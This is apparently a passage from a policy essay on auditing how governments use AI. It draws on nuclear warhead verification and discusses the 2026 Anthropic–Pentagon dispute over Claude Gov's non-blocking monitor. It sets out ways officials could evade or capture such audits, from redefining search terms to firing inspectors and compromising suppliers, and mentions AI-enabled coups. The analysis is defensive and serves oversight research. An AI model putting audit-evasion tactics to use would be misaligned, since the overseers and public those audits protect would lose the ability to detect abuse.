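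In the UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, a country with nuclear weapons and one without jointly designed and built an information barrier, so that neither had to accept a device the other had made alone. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain sending the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the weapon material.

A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass a check on a few attributes. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed instead comparing each warhead with a trusted reference warhead, using a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof.

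1. The owner knows how many neutrons pass through the reference warhead and reach each detector. Suppose one detector would count 300.
2. The owner secretly loads that detector with 700 counts beforehand, to bring the expected total to 1,000. Every other detector gets whatever it needs to reach the same total.
3. The owner prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the warhead under test.
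4. A neutron source shines through both objects, and the inspector reads the totals. If the objects match, every detector shows about 1,000.

The inspector learns nothing about the design from a row of identical numbers. The random variation also reveals nothing, as long as the owner's loaded counts vary in the same way as real ones, because the variation in the total then depends only on the total. If a fake let 400 neutrons through, its detector would show about 1,100 instead of about 1,000. That difference would stand out, because chance usually moves a count of 1,000 by only about 32. An owner could load one set of detectors to suit the fake, but the inspector would have an even chance of using that set on the reference warhead, where the totals would be wrong.

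In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston tested the idea with cubes of steel and aluminium rather than warheads. The method also needs a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. An AI audit has the same difficulty, because both sides must accept that its log is genuine.

No known arms control treaty has used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge measurement to confirm a warhead. Treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which are large enough to count, so negotiators could avoid the harder problem of confirming warheads. Neither side could easily trust the measuring equipment either, because the warhead's owner worries that it reveals secret information and the inspector worries that someone has rigged it to report a pass.

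States have accepted inspections with much simpler privacy protections. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their shape. They could also use neutron detectors to check the host's claim that an object was non-nuclear. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

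This history suggests that states might agree to publish commitments, or count chips, well before they let an AI auditor read their instructions. It also gives little reason to expect that a working prototype will lead to a treaty. An AI treaty would be harder to verify than a nuclear one in one respect, because a government can copy a model far more easily than a warhead.

### What AI companies have agreed to

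AI companies have so far accepted outside checks mainly on their models. Anthropic supplied an old public model for the 2024 enclave trial, and Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for the 2026 double-blind tests. Isaac and colleagues argue that the double-blind tests made Google's results more credible. Google also gave up little secrecy, because the tests involved no users' instructions.

The US government has expanded its own testing too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the government test powerful models. In June President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Newsday, lets officials examine the security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Developers can choose whether to take part.

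The White House accord came on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised four layers of protection:

- Each company will monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats.
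- An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator will check it again.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law and doesn't create a common auditor or a single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose a lenient auditor. The accord also deals mainly with models that misbehave. An auditor could confirm that the developer's model never hacks anything "in unintended ways" and have no reason to look at a break-in that the chief executive intended.

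California's SB 53, passed in 2025, goes a little further in covering internal use. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, and regularly send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a developer could comply fully without telling anyone what its government customers had asked for.

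Audit laws such as Illinois' SB 315 can compel a company to accept an outside examiner, which the accord can't. Whether such a law covers how AI is used depends on what the examiner must check. An examiner who compares a developer's conduct with its published safety framework will mostly read test results and descriptions of safeguards. The examiner would need to read the instructions given to the AI only if the framework contained a promise about them, such as "no executive may approve his own request".

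| Arrangement | Does anyone have to take part? | What outsiders check | Does it cover how people use the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave trials, 2024 and 2026 | No | Answers to test questions | No |
| Federal testing before release | No | A model's security risks | No |
| White House accord | No | A company's controls and monitoring | Only where monitoring happens to record misuse |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, large developers | Published frameworks and reported risks | Partly, for catastrophic risks from internal use |

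The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to embed evaluators could cover more than models, but the agreements signed so far focus on models, as the earlier sections showed.

### What Anthropic could see of the Pentagon's use

Even the company that supplies an AI model may know little about how a government uses it. This became clear in a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

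The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department demanded a new clause permitting "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop its two remaining limits.

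On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without limits. The judge noted that these threats were inconsistent, since the first treats a company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth made the exclusion formal on 3 March.

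Throughout the argument, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits. It couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't change the model or switch it off after delivery. A monitor in Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. If the department had accepted the limits and then ignored them, Anthropic would have had no technical way to find out.

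Asking questions also proved risky. In its memo justifying the exclusion, the department complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations. The complaint referred to one executive's comment to a software vendor, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. An official also objected to the company's offer to consider exceptions to its limits if the department called for permission in real time. A commander could reasonably worry about the delay from such a call during a battle. An audit afterwards would avoid that delay, but Anthropic had no records to audit.

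The courts then disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a second exclusion under a different statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers risks from "any person".

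By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges accepted the department's fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this statute also required malicious intent.

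The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider in October (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The department was already replacing Anthropic, and by September it had nearly finished doing so for classified work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

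The appeals ruling could discourage suppliers from building in audits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the statute against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Under the earlier proposal, for example, chips would refuse to run a model until they had recorded each job, and an agency could describe that refusal as a risk to its operations. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argued that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the department dislikes could lead to exclusion.

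A system that only records AI use and never blocks it would be easier to defend. Claude Gov's risk scores were already something like this. The department could publish daily cryptographic commitments to the scores and prompts, and an inspector or court could open some of them later. Anthropic would still not see any of the records, and the system would not delay operations.

### Audits that Congress could order

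The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that people's privacy shouldn't depend on which companies choose to help with surveillance, and that Congress should set the limits. This is a sound objection to relying on suppliers, even well-intentioned ones, because they answer to their owners, have contracts to protect, and may change their minds.

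Forethought proposes several ways for Congress to oversee government AI:

- The law would require agencies to log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Officials would then need a lawful basis for destroying them.
- Software would send suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance.
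- The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in national security work.
- Staff in secret programmes would have a clearer right to report abuses to Congress.

The first proposal would help with the largest gap in the Anthropic case, because the agency that gives the instructions would have to keep the records. The second would need some changes to detect abuse by officials, since software designed to detect misbehaving models may not flag one that does exactly what an official asked. The GAO, which doesn't report to the president, could ask about the official.

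Forethought also wants people to pilot auditing tools for classified work, as some already have for companies that use a lot of AI labour. It sees an opportunity in the military and intelligence bills that Congress must pass every year. It concedes that some rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, and favours safeguards that have little effect on capability. A commitment to a log would affect capability less than requiring two officers to approve every request.

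Such oversight would be new. Even the contracts between AI companies and the military became public partly through a lawsuit (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The instructions officials send under those contracts are more sensitive than the contracts themselves.

### How officials could weaken an audit they had accepted

The easiest way for an official to escape the audit may be to narrow its question rather than break its cryptography. If the regulator's search covers requests to profile journalists, for example, the government could redefine "journalist" to mean someone with an official press card. The enclave, the log and the proof would all still work, but the answer would be "false" even if officials had profiled a dozen bloggers without press cards.

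Officials can also change the rules that auditors check use against. In January 2026, before the deadline he gave Anthropic, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. An auditor checking compliance with such a contract would have to decide what the law allows, and the government's lawyers would interpret the law first. A new legal opinion could permit a use that previously counted as a violation, even if no one altered the records.

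Officials could also undermine an audit through secrecy. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the White House planned to share its rules for testing AI models only with selected companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish them. A government could treat an audit of AI use the same way. If it classified both the questions and the answers, the public would know only that an audit had taken place.

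Leaders can also replace the overseers. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate abuses inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge found the dismissals unlawful later that year but didn't reinstate the inspectors. A replacement overseer could keep every technical part of an audit running but stop following up on its results.

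A government can also force people to surrender encryption keys. In 2013 the FBI obtained court orders for the private encryption key of Lavabit, an email service that Edward Snowden had used. The key could have exposed the traffic of all Lavabit's customers, not just Snowden's. The owner eventually handed it over and shut the service down.

Splitting the key to the records among several people makes misuse harder. If any *k* of *n* holders can open the records, then *k* of them can also misuse the records, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block an audit by refusing to help. With five holders and a threshold of three, it takes three people either to misuse the records or to block an audit. Raising the threshold to five would protect the records better but let any one holder stop every audit. Neither threshold protects the records if one new law can compel all five holders to open them.

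A government may also have controlled the supplier from the start. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, many of which chose it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 2020 the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two agencies had it sell weakened machines, which let them read the customers' messages. The Germans left in the 1990s, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

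Crypto AG's customers could use the machines every day without noticing anything wrong. Most of its employees didn't know about the weaknesses either, and in 1977 the company dismissed an engineer who had fixed them in machines sold to Syria. A reputation for neutrality can make a company more useful to an intelligence agency. The case is a warning for any overseer who buys enclaves, proof software or an auditing model from a single trusted supplier.

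### Safeguards that would have to exist beforehand

One defence is to require approval from several branches of government. Shares of the audit key could go to the agency, a court, the GAO, and members of the legislature from both the governing party and the opposition. If an audit required any three shares, the agency couldn't block it alone and the opposition couldn't search state secrets alone. The same group could approve any change to the audit questions. This protection would weaken if one party captured most of these institutions, so the holders should take office in different ways and at different times.

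Gradual capture of audits is a realistic danger. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, describes how elected leaders can take over a state by filling courts and legislatures with loyalists. He considers Venezuela the clearest case and says it is often hard to tell when the old order ended. Powerful actors could weaken an audit just as gradually, by postponing inspections and leaving posts vacant.

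Each quarter, the inspector, the court and the agency would have to sign a statement that the audit had taken place under the agreed rules. If a signature was missing after 14 days, the witnesses of the public log would automatically publish a notice naming who had not signed, without needing anyone's permission. The notice should reveal only the missing signature, because publishing the records whenever an office missed a deadline would endanger informants.

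Some companies have tried a simpler version, called a warrant canary. They regularly state that they have received no secret surveillance orders, and if the statement disappears, readers may infer that they have received one. Reddit's statement disappeared from its transparency report in 2016, but the company wouldn't explain why, so outsiders couldn't be sure what had happened. A fixed deadline and a named signatory would reduce this uncertainty.

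Davidson's account of military coups suggests why a public notice might matter. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he explains that a minority can win if it convinces soldiers that everyone else already supports it. Most may privately object, but each obeys because he expects the others to. A notice that everyone saw at the same time could likewise help opponents coordinate, because each would know that the others had seen it. Nobody has tested this with an AI audit, and a leader who controlled most news outlets could suppress the notice or call it a technical fault.

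The rules also need to exist before a crisis. Forethought expects that a government-run AI project would probably begin in an emergency, when officials tend to use whatever plan is already available. It wants a plan prepared now that includes a board representing several interests, compulsory outside audits, oversight that works with classified material, and sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Politicians may also accept limits more readily if they don't know who will be in power when the limits take effect.

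The law could also slow changes to the audit's questions by requiring officials to publish each change, or a sealed commitment to it if the change is secret, 90 days before it takes effect. The legislature would have time to object, and a later court could see exactly what had changed.

New START inspections were first interrupted for an innocent reason and later ended, so an audit law should limit how long audits can be suspended for any reason, even a good one. It could also attach the sunset clause to the government's permission to use the model. If two quarters passed without a completed audit, the permission would expire, and officials who wanted to keep using the model would have to ask the legislature to renew it.
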